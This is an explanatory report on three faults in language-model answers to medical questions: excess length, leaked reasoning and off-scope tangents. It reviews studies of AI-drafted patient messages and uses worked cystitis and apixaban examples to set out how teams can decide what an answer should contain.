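# Excess length, leaked reasoning and off-scope content in language-model answers to clinical questions

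## Three faults in medical answers from language models

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then writes new text, a few characters at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models, and patients, carers and clinicians bring them medical questions every day. Even an answer that names the right drug at the right dose can serve its reader badly. It may take five paragraphs to say what needed one line (verbosity), include the model's working notes and second thoughts (a reasoning leak), or discuss scans and diagnoses that nobody asked about (an off-scope tangent). These faults can have different causes, and a team that runs a medical chatbot has to tell them apart before it can fix any of them.

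### Who asks, and on what scale

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reports in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 230 million people a week ask it health and wellness questions. That count includes questions about insurance and habits as well as lab results and symptoms, so the number asking what a doctor would call a clinical question must be smaller. Still, OpenAI cites billions of health messages a week in the same post. It had earlier reported that about seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours (Healthcare Dive, January 2026). Many of these people presumably have no professional at hand to tell them which part of a long answer matters.

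These are a company's figures about its own product, but independent polling is consistent with them. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 American adults in May and found that 29% use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before, and that 44% had little or no confidence that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot. An earlier poll, KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that most users turned to the tools because they wanted quick advice. People also ask on behalf of others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October US users sent more than 40 million messages a week about somebody else's healthcare.

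Clinicians also use AI for medical questions. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), and 39% reported using AI for summaries of research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. For help with diagnosis, the figure was 17%. The survey's headline figure for AI use, 81%, includes physicians who were unsure what AI their practice offered; 72% reported at least one actual use. The company behind OpenEvidence, a health AI tool for doctors, estimates that 40% of US doctors open it daily, according to AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the survey unless nearly every doctor who summarises research with AI uses OpenEvidence every day, or doctors also use it for other things.

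A doctor who asks about a dose will probably recognise an irrelevant paragraph and skip it, losing some time, but a patient may not know that it is irrelevant. The patient's doctor may never see the answer. In the AMA survey, 30% of physicians thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them so.

### How a model produces an answer

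Many current models write in two stages. Starting from the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions, and the user's message, the model first writes a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, in which it works through the problem. It then writes the final answer for the user. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for a model released in September, the company trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good results. During training, the models learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes.

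Such a trace is untidy by design. For a question about a prescription, it might include a first choice of drug, a switch to another because the patient is pregnant, and two checks of the dose. These steps may help the model reach a correct answer, but very few of them are useful to the person who asked.

The same model writes the reasoning trace and the answer in one continuous run of text, with access to the whole trace as it writes the answer. Software uses a marker between the two parts to hide the trace from the user. Some models have both a thinking mode, which produces a separate trace, and a non-thinking mode, which does not. Any working the model writes in non-thinking mode appears in the answer, where the user sees it.

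### Telling the faults apart

Verbosity means using more words than an answer's useful content requires. A long answer is not always verbose, since a question about a patient with kidney failure, a drug allergy and a resistant infection may need one in which every line is useful. OpenAI makes the same distinction in its system card, where it says that extra length can carry valuable information but needless length makes an answer less useful to the public and clinicians. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, or roughly 500 words, on HealthBench Professional, the company's test of questions from clinical work. This average does not show whether the answers were too long, because that depends on the questions.

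A reasoning leak occurs when working notes, self-correction or reasoning markers appear in the final answer. Typical signs are a sentence that begins with "wait", a reference to the reader as "the user", or a plan for the answer in place of the answer. If a clinician asks why one antibiotic is preferable to another, the reasons belong in the reply because they are an explanation written for her. An open correction of a mistake the model made earlier in the conversation also belongs there. A sentence is a leak if it addresses only the model's own task and not the reader's need.

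An off-scope tangent is content that neither answers the question nor is needed for the reader's safety or decision. A warning that the user did not ask for is still in scope if ignoring it could hurt somebody.

Leaked reasoning and tangents both lengthen an answer, so on a strict reading both are also verbosity. It is more practical to give each surplus sentence its most specific name and keep "verbosity" for too many words about relevant material, such as a conclusion stated twice, a question read back to the person who asked it, or a repeated caveat. Each fault can then occur alone. An answer that gives the correct dose three times is verbose but contains no leaked reasoning or tangents. A one-line answer that ends "5 days or 7? No, 5" contains leaked reasoning but is otherwise sound.

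Tangents can be short, accurate and well written, which makes them easy to miss. For example, doctors have long sorted urinary infections into "uncomplicated" and "complicated". *EAU Guidelines on Urological Infections* (Bonkat, Kranz and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing these categories with "localised" and "systemic". If a clinician asked only for a dose, a model that also mentioned this change would be giving her accurate information she did not need.

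### A worked example

Suppose a clinician asks for the first-line drug, dose and duration for uncomplicated cystitis (a bladder infection) in a non-pregnant woman with normal kidney function. The question and the two answers below are invented for illustration; no real system produced the answers.

Answers about drug treatment for cystitis in women are easy to check against the European Association of Urology's current guideline on urological infections (EAU, 2026), which recommends four first-line drugs: fosfomycin trometamol, pivmecillinam, nitrofurantoin and nitroxoline. The dose of nitrofurantoin in its monohydrate/macrocrystal form is 100 mg twice daily for five days. The microcrystal form is taken four times a day, so an answer that doesn't name the form leaves out information the prescriber needs.

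Guidance from other countries differs at the edges. *Acute Uncomplicated UTIs in Adults* (2024), a review in the journal *American Family Physician*, also has nitrofurantoin for five days among its first-line options. NICE's *UTI (lower)* (2019), from the body that issues clinical guidance in England, gives the same dose for three days. Nitrofurantoin is the only drug that all three sources place in the first line, which is a fair reason to name it, although by the European list an answer of fosfomycin, 3 g once, would be just as correct. For a clinician who follows the European guideline, a good answer is one sentence long:

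> First-line treatment is nitrofurantoin monohydrate/macrocrystals, 100 mg by mouth twice daily for 5 days.

An answer for a colleague in England would end "for 3 days". If it is unclear where the reader works, the system could add the difference in a short clause.

The answer rightly leaves out a warning about kidneys, which would only have repeated information the clinician had given. If she had not given it, the answer should have included one of the guideline limits. EAU rules out nitrofurantoin when the estimated filtration rate, a measure of kidney function, is below 30, and NICE sets the limit at 45.

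The bad answer opens with the same sentence and then carries on.

| Text of the constructed bad answer | What it is |
|---|---|
| First-line treatment is nitrofurantoin monohydrate/macrocrystals, 100 mg by mouth twice daily for 5 days. | The complete answer |
| Wait, the user said normal kidney function, so I should check whether the dose changes; no, it stays the same. | Reasoning leak |
| Arrange a renal and bladder ultrasound to exclude stones or obstruction, and a CT scan if the ultrasound is abnormal. | Off-scope tangent |
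| In summary, the recommended first-line treatment for this patient is nitrofurantoin, 100 mg twice daily for 5 days. | Verbosity (repeated conclusion) |

The first 14 words give the clinician everything she asked for, but the answer continues for another 58. The leaked sentence is accurate and describes a sensible check, which would have done no harm in the reasoning trace. The closing summary is also accurate and might be welcome at the end of two pages, but here it comes three sentences after the statement it repeats.

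The imaging advice is the most serious of the additions, because somebody might act on it. It describes a workup, meaning the tests, examinations and referrals used to investigate a problem. EAU bases the diagnosis of cystitis in a woman without other risk factors on a focused history of her symptoms and the absence of vaginal discharge. It gives weak support to a urine dipstick test, reserves urine culture for particular situations such as pregnancy or atypical symptoms, and does not include imaging in its diagnostic recommendations for the condition. According to the American review, too, typical symptoms without discharge are enough for a diagnosis without further tests. The model's unrequested advice therefore goes beyond what either source supports.

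The verdict would change if the woman also had a fever and flank pain. She would then no longer fit the guideline's definition of cystitis, and a sentence about a more serious infection would be the most important one in the reply. Other cases are debatable even when all the facts are known. The same guideline strongly recommends that doctors tell women about ways to treat cystitis without antibiotics and share the decision with them, but the clinician asked only which drug to prescribe. Careful readers could reasonably disagree about whether the reply should include half a sentence on the alternatives.

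### From faults to repairs

To compare answers at scale, developers use a rubric and a grader. The rubric is a list of criteria with positive or negative points, and the grader is the person or model that decides which criteria an answer meets. OpenAI, for example, turns physicians' comments on example responses into rubrics for its health tests. Both answers above would get full marks on a rubric with points only for the drug, the dose and the duration.

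So a good score does not show that an answer is fit to read, and the team responsible for a deployed system has to do more than raise it. The team first has to decide what the reader needs in order to judge which sentences are surplus. Cutting too much causes an omission, the absence of something the reader needed, which in medicine may well be the worse mistake. The team then has to find the cause of each fault. The leaked sentence might come from software that failed to separate trace from answer, the summary from training that favoured long replies, and the ultrasound from an instruction to be thorough. An instruction to "be brief" might shorten all three without fixing any of them. Finally, the team has to measure how often each fault occurs, make the correction that fits the cause, and test the corrected system on new questions, checking both for the faults and for any useful content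 removed with them.

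## What these faults cost clinicians and patients

Some of the most useful evidence on surplus text comes from doctors who corrected a model's answers before patients could read them, because their deletions show what they thought patients didn't need. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists at two branches of an Indian eye hospital answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery, taken from a patient chatbot already in use in India.

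Each doctor wrote a third of their answers from scratch and edited a draft by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for another third. For the rest, they typed instructions and the model revised its own draft. Different doctors used each of the three methods on every question, which gave 432 answers. Doctors who had not worked on a question then rated its answers without knowing which method had produced each one.

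| | Writing from scratch | Editing the draft | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of final answer | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Drafts changed | no draft | 34 of 144 (23.6%) | 51 of 144 (35.4%) |
| Average time, all answers | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time, changed drafts only | no draft | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Ratings of an answer as harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |

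When the doctors edited drafts directly, they made 39 deletions, 27 substitutions and 14 additions. The edited drafts shrank by about a quarter, from 356 characters to 264, but were still almost three times as long as the answers the doctors wrote themselves. One doctor cut a remark that drugs used during surgery might cause drowsiness. The doctors almost never kept closing lines such as "consult your doctor".

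In group discussions afterwards, the doctors described the drafts as generally accurate but too long, and worried that the length would confuse patients. One complained that with AI "a short answer becomes a long answer". If a patient asked whether he could swim after surgery, this doctor would simply say no. The drafts averaged only about 60 words, but that may be 50 more than a yes-or-no question needs, so a team can't rely on a word limit just because it sounds low.

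The doctors found it harder to shorten a draft by instructing the model than they expected from a tool meant to save typing. They needed 134 instructions to change 51 answers, and two answers took seven rounds each. One doctor said she could not give all her instructions at once because a long draft makes several points and each needs its own change. The model also made mistakes, such as removing the second sentence of an answer when told to remove the third. Across direct editing and instructions together, the doctors made 63 deletions and 43 additions, a much smaller share of deletions than in direct editing alone. Some doctors found instructions convenient for adding material because the model placed the new sentence for them.

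Doctors may have wanted some of the 110 unedited drafts to be shorter, since several said they left text alone unless it was completely wrong. In one draft, the advice to patients was to wait a week before washing their hair. The doctor who reviewed it would have said two weeks but left it unchanged.

Raters scored answers that began as model drafts significantly higher for accuracy, completeness and safety than answers doctors wrote from scratch. When a patient asked whether to take their usual blood-pressure medicine on the day of surgery, one very short reply in the study said only to follow the doctor's instructions, and the raters marked it low for completeness. The doctors seem to have wanted answers shorter than the drafts but fuller than the ones they typed themselves under time pressure.

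### Does length itself lower ratings?

If readers disliked length itself, ratings should fall as word counts rise. Guo, Lai and colleagues checked this in diabetes counselling in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026). They built 12 cases around recordings from continuous glucose monitors, sensors that track sugar levels through the day, and wrote 12 patient questions for each. Six senior UK diabetes clinicians answered the questions, as did a system that combined OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with passages retrieved from guidelines and patient leaflets. Three clinicians rated each answer on six qualities, including accuracy, clarity and empathy, without knowing who had written it.

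The system's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' 73, although the researchers had suggested that clinicians write 150 to 250. The system scored 4.37 out of 5 overall, and the clinicians scored 3.58. When the researchers added word count to their statistical model, they found no significant association with the overall rating, either in general or for one type of author in particular (all P values were above 0.14). Longer clinician answers did receive slightly lower empathy scores, by roughly a quarter of a point per 100 extra words, but longer system answers did not.

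This result is evidence against the claim that readers rate an answer lower merely because it is long. The clinicians themselves averaged anywhere from 40 to 191 words, so a strong dislike of length could have shown up in the ratings.

This study does not show that padding is harmless. The longer answers may have been longer because they contained more useful information, and the rating form had no item for concision. Agreement between individual raters was low, which makes a weak effect hard to detect. The raters also guessed the author correctly in 81% of cases, so their opinion of AI writing may have influenced their scores. A sharper test, which this study did not include, would show people the same answer with and without its surplus sentences.

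Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages*, found that primary care physicians rated AI drafts higher than health professionals' replies for communication and similarly for information. But they called the AI drafts unhelpful or irrelevant more often than the professionals' replies, so a reader can like how a draft is written and still find it of little use.

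Patients can share the preference. Healio's *Reassuring findings show that patients are open to AI-drafted messages* (2025) reports on a Duke University study in which patients were more satisfied with AI-drafted messages than with clinicians' own, though less so when they learned that AI was involved. Both studies compared authors rather than lengths, so a kinder tone or fuller information could explain the preference just as well as word count.

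Fuller drafts may even need less editing. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) covers 51 messages from cancer patients. Clinicians preferred drafts from two models run by the institution to drafts from Epic, a health-record software supplier, and thought the institution's drafts would take less effort to edit. The drafts differed most in completeness and empathy. Models trained on people's ratings can learn from such preferences to write at length, and some graders lower the scores of long answers to compensate.

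A reviewer who wants to mark down a long answer needs a more specific reason than its length. The answer may take too long to read, make its key point hard to find, contain more statements that could be wrong, or lead to unnecessary tests. The evidence for these problems varies in strength.

### Reading time

Reading time is the cost researchers have measured most directly, because health-record software logs how long clinicians spend on each message. Several health systems have tried tools that draft replies to patients' messages for clinicians to check. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, and the measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

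Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, studied 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health. With access to drafts, physicians spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent significantly longer replies, so some of the extra length evidently reached patients. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, note that these physicians tended to keep a draft's pleasantries while changing its substance.

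Results were similar at a Dutch hospital. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), clinicians started from the draft for 58% of messages. Those who kept a good part of it spent less time writing but more time reading before they acted, and their total time in the inbox hardly changed. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found no change in reading, writing or overall reply time. But clinicians in that study reported a lighter task load and less emotional exhaustion, perhaps because editing is less tiring than composing.

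*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patient messages. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, which gave staff extra text to look through. Physicians favoured shorter drafts, while clinical support staff preferred more empathetic ones. Using a draft saved clinicians about 20 seconds, or 7% of response time, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

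*AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) summarises a retrospective study in which replies became slower after clinicians adopted a drafting tool, but were faster when they used it. After-hours work did not fall. Clinicians may use drafts mainly for easy messages, in which case the drafts would explain only part of the faster replies.

Physicians spend much of their editing time on problems that have little to do with verbosity. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) reports on a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of how long physicians spent on different kinds of edit. Messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but scheduling edits were so frequent that they took the most time in total. A draft with the wrong appointment details would still need correcting if it were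 shorter.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much clinicians would edit AI-drafted replies to patients, not how long the editing would take. Dartmouth's article about the paper, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), makes the widely reported claim that physicians may spend more time editing these drafts than they would need to write a reply themselves, but no one has measured this.

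The researchers collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care clinicians at one health system and set some aside for testing. They also built a smaller public test of 100 partly synthetic messages. For each message, a judge model checked each sentence of a clinician's reply for matching content in the AI draft. Draft content that matched nothing in the reply counted as a deletion the clinician would have to make, and reply sentences without a match counted as additions.

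On the public test, clinicians would have kept an estimated 20% of a draft by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 17% of one by Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the second clinician would still have kept only 26%. Differences in how clinicians write to patients therefore probably explain most of the mismatch, and padding can explain only part of it.

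Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the paper, told Dartmouth that colleagues save about 25% of their time with drafts of shorter messages. He guessed that a draft helps substantially only if the physician has to edit less than 30% of it. Both figures are impressions from practice, and the team has not yet timed the editing.

In the cataract study, doctors using direct editing spent an average of 28 seconds per answer, against 52 when writing their own. Nearly all of that saving came from drafts they left unchanged, which took about 21 seconds each, by subtraction. Drafts they changed took 50 seconds, almost as long as writing an answer. If surplus text prompts a doctor to edit a draft, it can cancel the time the draft was supposed to save.

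There is direct evidence that drafts take time to read and correct. How much of that time is due to surplus words can only be inferred, because these studies compared drafts with no drafts, or one way of editing with another, and did not vary the amount of padding. A doctor who must approve a message has to read all of it, whereas one who asks a chatbot her own question can stop when she has what she needs.

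### Buried key points

A long answer can contain the right advice and still leave the reader unsure what to do. One ophthalmologist in the study by Sharma and colleagues described "a maze of information in the AI answers" and said it was not trivial to read eight lines and decide what to add or delete. He knew the subject thoroughly, and a patient would have to make sense of the same eight lines without that knowledge.

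Clinicians also complain about the length of AI-drafted consultation notes. In the interviews for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, one participant called the drafts "too wordy and paragraphy". Others cut repeated plans and minor details because they thought the notes were too long for colleagues or patients to read.

Some evidence also suggests that drafts supply the wrong information for the question. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* assessed AI replies to primary care messages against standards for good medical communication. Among 139 replies to general, non-clerical messages, the delivery of information was a limitation in 56 (40.3%) and a strength in 38 (27.3%). One recurring problem was that the information in the reply poorly matched what the patient needed to know. This could mean too much information, too little or the wrong information,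 so the 40.3% does not measure how often excess text buried the advice.

The cataract, diabetes and Duke studies did not test whether patients miss the key point. The cataract study included no patients. The raters in the diabetes study were specialists, and Guo and colleagues suggest future research on how well patients understand the answers and how they respond to concise summaries compared with detailed prose. The Duke study asked patients for their opinions of the messages, but patients can like a message they have misunderstood. Drafts can also be hard to follow for reasons besides length. The AI drafts that primary care physicians admired for their communication were less readable than the professionals' replies, which is a particular concern for patients with limited health literacy or limited English.

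The harm to patients from buried advice is still an inference from clinicians' judgement, though a plausible one, since most users in KFF's polling turned to AI for quick advice. Satisfaction scores would not show whether patients miss the advice or whether extra warnings make them more anxious. To test the first directly, researchers could give patients either a short or a padded version of the same answer and ask them a day later what they were supposed to do. The same design could measure anxiety.

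### More statements that can be wrong

Each added statement is another chance for error. If each statement had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an answer with five statements would contain at least one error about 5% of the time, and an answer with twenty about 18% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, because one mistake about the case can make several statements wrong, but the risk still grows with the number of statements.

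One draft in the cataract study advised patients to fast for six hours before surgery. A doctor corrected this because the operation usually needs only local anaesthetic and a two-hour fast. Burdick also observed that longer drafts can include incorrect information.

Comparisons between models and clinicians do not show this pattern, however. In the diabetes study, raters flagged a safety concern in about 10% of ratings for both the system's answers and the clinicians', although the system wrote nearly three times as many words. In the cataract study, the longer answers were rated harmful less often than the short ones. A model may make fewer errors per statement than a hurried clinician, and a fuller answer may include a precaution that a short one leaves out. These studies can't separate such effects because the answers differed in both author and length.

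The raters explained only 23 of their flags in writing, and 20 of those comments concerned the system's answers. Thirteen were about eligibility for GLP-1 drugs, a class of medicines for diabetes and weight loss, under the weight criteria of England's National Health Service. A general statement about a drug that is true in one country can be misleading in another, and an answer that never mentions the drug avoids this problem.

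Even accurate statements take effort to verify. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on whether patients were keeping to their treatment. They changed only about 8% of the content but did not report saving significant time, because they were responsible for every line and had to check it all. The study was a 24-case pilot of reports rather than answers to questions, but the same need to check would apply to any draft that a clinician signs.

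Leaked reasoning may include a dose that the model discarded before its final answer, and a reader who skims could mistake that dose for the recommendation. This danger is also inferred, because none of the three studies that analysed content in the most detail (those on cataracts, diabetes and primary care messages) counted leaks separately.

### Prompts to unnecessary tests

The ultrasound in the constructed cystitis answer was off-scope, and somebody might act on it. Seegmiller and colleagues found evidence that models raise such matters more readily than clinicians do. They used a second model to sort each reply's sentences by theme. Medical assessment, such as explaining a test result or a possible diagnosis, appeared in 89% of drafts from models without special adaptation and in 34% of clinicians' replies. Medical planning, which includes recommending tests and treatment, appeared in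 82% of the drafts and 19% of the clinicians' replies.

Clinicians were much more likely than the AI drafts to ask for information before offering any. They asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, compared with 2% of the drafts. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux wrote in about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medicine. Her physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant.

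According to the paper, so much assessment and planning can lead to overdiagnosis and overtreatment, but its figures do not measure either. A plan may be what the patient needs, and the planning category covers treatment as well as tests. The drafts came from three small open models with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so larger systems might behave differently. Still, some of the San Diego physicians made a related complaint about GPT-4, a much larger model. They found its drafts too focused on visits.

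A surplus recommendation leads to an unnecessary test only if the model makes it, the clinician leaves it in, and the patient acts on it. There is good evidence for the first step. The doctor who let the hair-washing advice stand shows that the second can happen, at least with minor points. The third is an inference, because the studies of drafts did not track which tests patients later had. When a patient asks a chatbot directly, there is no clinician to remove a surplus recommendation such as the ultrasound.

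## Deciding what belongs in an answer

When no clinician reads an answer before the patient does, the team behind the chatbot has to decide in advance what the answer should contain. It is safer to work out from the question what the reader needs before reading the model's draft, because well-written tangents are easy to miss.

### A procedure for sorting content

The team can take a typical question and go through these steps:

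1. Name the decision the reader faces, and note the facts they have already given.
2. Write the least that would let them make that decision. The question requires this content.
3. Ask whether the reader could come to serious harm that they may not know about and could avoid. If so, add the warning and tell them what to do instead.
4. Ask what this reader is most likely to want next, and offer it in one line.
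5. Leave out everything else, even if it is accurate.

To check an existing draft, a reviewer puts each sentence through steps 2 to 4 and cuts it if it fits none of them.

Step 3 is the hardest to apply, because almost any medical sentence can count as a precaution if the reviewer asks only whether it might help somebody. As a rule, a precaution belongs in the answer only if something in the message makes the harm more likely for this reader than for others who might ask. An offer can save space, since "I can suggest exercises for the pain" takes seven words and the exercises might take 200. But offers should be used sparingly, because one at the end of every answer soon becomes another stock closing line.

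No study has tested this procedure as a whole. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) recommends a similar one for test-case writers. Before they see any response, they should specify the audience, the decision and the acceptable alternatives, and separate mandatory safety content from useful but optional caveats.

### A warning the reader did not ask for

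Someone who takes apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, might ask what dose of ibuprofen to take for back pain. An answer that gave only a standard dose would be brief and on topic, but dangerous. According to the NHS's *Cautions with other medicines*, people on apixaban should not take ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees, because ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely. They can take paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US).

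An answer invented for illustration might read:

> Don't take ibuprofen while you're on apixaban unless a doctor has said you can, because together they make serious bleeding more likely. You can take paracetamol instead, following the dose on the packet. Keep taking your apixaban as usual. If you have already taken ibuprofen, get medical help straight away if you have black stools, cough up blood or bruise badly.

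The reader is deciding how to relieve the pain, so the answer must include the advice on paracetamol, even though they named a different drug. The table sorts this advice and other content a model might produce.

| Possible content | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The usual ibuprofen dose | Leave out | The reader might act on it |
| Avoid ibuprofen because of bleeding | Include for safety | Serious, avoidable and specific to this reader |
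| Take paracetamol | Include | It meets the need behind the question |
| Keep taking apixaban | Include for safety | The reader might stop the wrong drug |
| Signs of serious bleeding | Include, in one sentence | The reader may already have taken ibuprofen |
| Exercises and other ways to ease the pain | Offer in one line | A likely next question |
| Scans, blood tests and a physiotherapy referral | Leave out | Nothing in the message calls for them |
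| Apixaban and St John's wort | Leave out | True, but unrelated to the question |

The sentence about continuing apixaban belongs in the answer because a patient who learns that two drugs don't mix may well stop taking the wrong one. The apixaban label from the FDA, the US drug regulator, has a boxed warning that stopping early raises the risk of clots. The bleeding signs, which come from Patient.info's *Can I take Apixaban and Ibuprofen together?*, are more debatable. They matter only if the reader has already taken ibuprofen, which is quite possible for someone in pain.

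Whether a warning belongs in an answer depends partly on the size of the risk. *Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs with anticoagulants after venous thromboembolism* (2025) followed 51,794 Danish patients who took anticoagulants such as apixaban after a clot in a vein. Some also took non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), the family of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. Hospitals diagnosed 3.5 bleeds per 100 patient-years without an NSAID and 6.3 with one, or one extra bleed for every 36 patients treated with an NSAID for a year. After adjustment for other differences between patients, the bleeding rate was 1.79 times as high with ibuprofen, and the rate of bleeding inside the skull was 3.22 times as high with any NSAID.

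Few people take ibuprofen for back pain for a whole year. If the extra risk were spread evenly over time, five days of treatment would cause roughly one extra bleed per 2,600 patients. This risk is small, and because the study was observational, other differences between the patients may explain part of it. The warning still belongs in the answer, because a bleed could be fatal and the patient could take paracetamol instead.

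A general back-pain workup does not belong in the answer, because the reader did not ask what was causing the pain and nothing in the message suggests that a scan would help. It is harder to decide whether to include a single sentence about emergency symptoms, such as new leg weakness or loss of bladder control. These symptoms are rare, but a reader who ignores them could suffer permanent damage, so reasonable reviewers might keep the sentence. They should recognise that this is an exception to the rule about facts in the message.

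If the reader mentioned a recent spinal injection, the reply should be ordered differently. Bristol Myers Squibb's *Important facts about ELIQUIS® (apixaban) tablets and ELIQUIS® SPRINKLE (apixaban)* states that people on the drug who have a spinal injection or puncture can develop a blood clot around the spine that causes paralysis, and that NSAIDs raise that risk. The back pain could be a sign of such a clot, so the reply should send the reader for urgent assessment before discussing painkillers.

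### Patients and specialists

The NHS advice makes an exception if a doctor has agreed to the ibuprofen. A doctor who asks the same question may be the one deciding whether to make it, so the dose left out of the patient's answer may belong in hers. She still needs the warning, in case she has overlooked the apixaban, but half a sentence is enough. She can also use the size of the risk, which would mean little to most patients.

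However, every added figure needs checking. *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving Direct Oral Anticoagulants*, a review for prescribers, calls avoiding NSAIDs a cornerstone of prevention and cites the Danish study in support. But it reports a 2.09-fold increase in bleeding inside the skull, which is the study's figure for bleeding of any kind. A model that copied the number from the review would pass the mistake on to the doctor.

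Answers for patients need plainer words, and it is easy to lose content when simplifying. *MIRA* (2026), a bilingual test of medical answers, instructs models to keep key facts, risk information and next steps when they use simpler language. This is difficult in practice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three models' answers to 30 questions from an online medical forum. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. The sample was small, but the result is a good reason for a team to keep the list of essential points short before simplifying the wording.

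Even less belongs in the answer when the question is urgent. If the person on apixaban wrote that they had just vomited blood, the reply should tell them to get emergency help and add very little else. Under Jiang and colleagues' rubric, an answer to an emergency gets full marks only if the advice to seek care is prominent, unambiguous and specific about the level of care. Naming several possible places to go earns no credit in itself.

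### When to ask instead of answering

Suppose a person asks for an ibuprofen dose and mentions no other medicines. It may be better for the model to ask "Do you take any other medicines or have any long-term conditions?" than to cover every case in which ibuprofen is a bad idea, such as blood thinners, previous stomach ulcers and some kinds of asthma. If the right advice depends on three yes-or-no facts, there are up to eight versions of the answer, and the reader has to find the one that applies to them.

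Ambiguous wording alone is a poor reason to ask a clarifying question. In an experiment on general factual questions, *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) uses the more practical test of whether the model could reliably give different answers to the different readings. If every reading leads to the same answer, the model should give it. The person on apixaban might or might not have a doctor's permission to take ibuprofen, but a short "unless" clause covers both cases, so the model doesn't need to ask.

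A model can also produce too many clarifying questions. *CLARA* (2026) describes a system for querying cancer-genomics data in ordinary language. In a stress test, the system caught every ambiguity that would have changed a result but needlessly interrupted 13 queries. A machine-learning classifier was more accurate overall and interrupted much less often, but it missed one ambiguity that would have changed a result. The better choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For a drug dose, omitting a necessary question is probably far more harmful than including an unnecessary one, unless there are so many questions that users stop reading them.

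In Jiang and colleagues' rubric, a model that fails to ask for an essential fact can score no more than 2 out of 5 for information seeking, however many other useful questions it asks. To get the top score, it must also avoid unnecessary questions. These rules suggest that a model should ask a single question when the missing fact would change the advice, the reader can supply it, and waiting is safe. If there are only two cases and each fits in a clause, the model can cover both instead of asking. If waiting is dangerous, it should give the safe instruction first and ask afterwards.

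### An efficiency scale that does not reward brevity

After sorting the content, a team also needs a way to describe answers that contain too much. Jiang and colleagues' rubric includes an efficiency scale, which rates how much of the written reasoning contributes to the clinical task. They warn that efficiency "should not be equated with brevity", and raters should not deduct marks for explanation that clarifies uncertainty, safety or the link between findings and decisions. Raters judge how much the unnecessary text gets in the way and do not have to estimate what percentage of the answer it makes up.

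| Score | What the rater sees, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| 5 | Each substantive step helps with the clinical task. The answer is concise but still explains what the reader needs to interpret it, judge its certainty and stay safe. |
| 4 | The answer is focused, with a little repetition or a few remarks that add nothing. |
| 3 | There is noticeable repetition or over-explanation, but the reader can still find and use the important reasoning. |
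| 2 | There is so much repetition, digression or elaboration that the important reasoning is hard to pick out. |
| 1 | Most of the text is repetitive, circular or irrelevant, and it largely hides what matters. |

A reply to the person on apixaban would probably score 3 if it gave the bleeding warning first and then a paragraph on scans. The same sentences in the opposite order might score 2, despite the identical word count, because the person would have to read about scans before reaching the warning.

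Separate scales cover completeness and harm avoidance, so an answer that is shorter because it leaves out essential content loses marks on those scales. Raters also record a safety flag for any answer that omits an essential safety action, and high scores elsewhere cannot cancel the flag.

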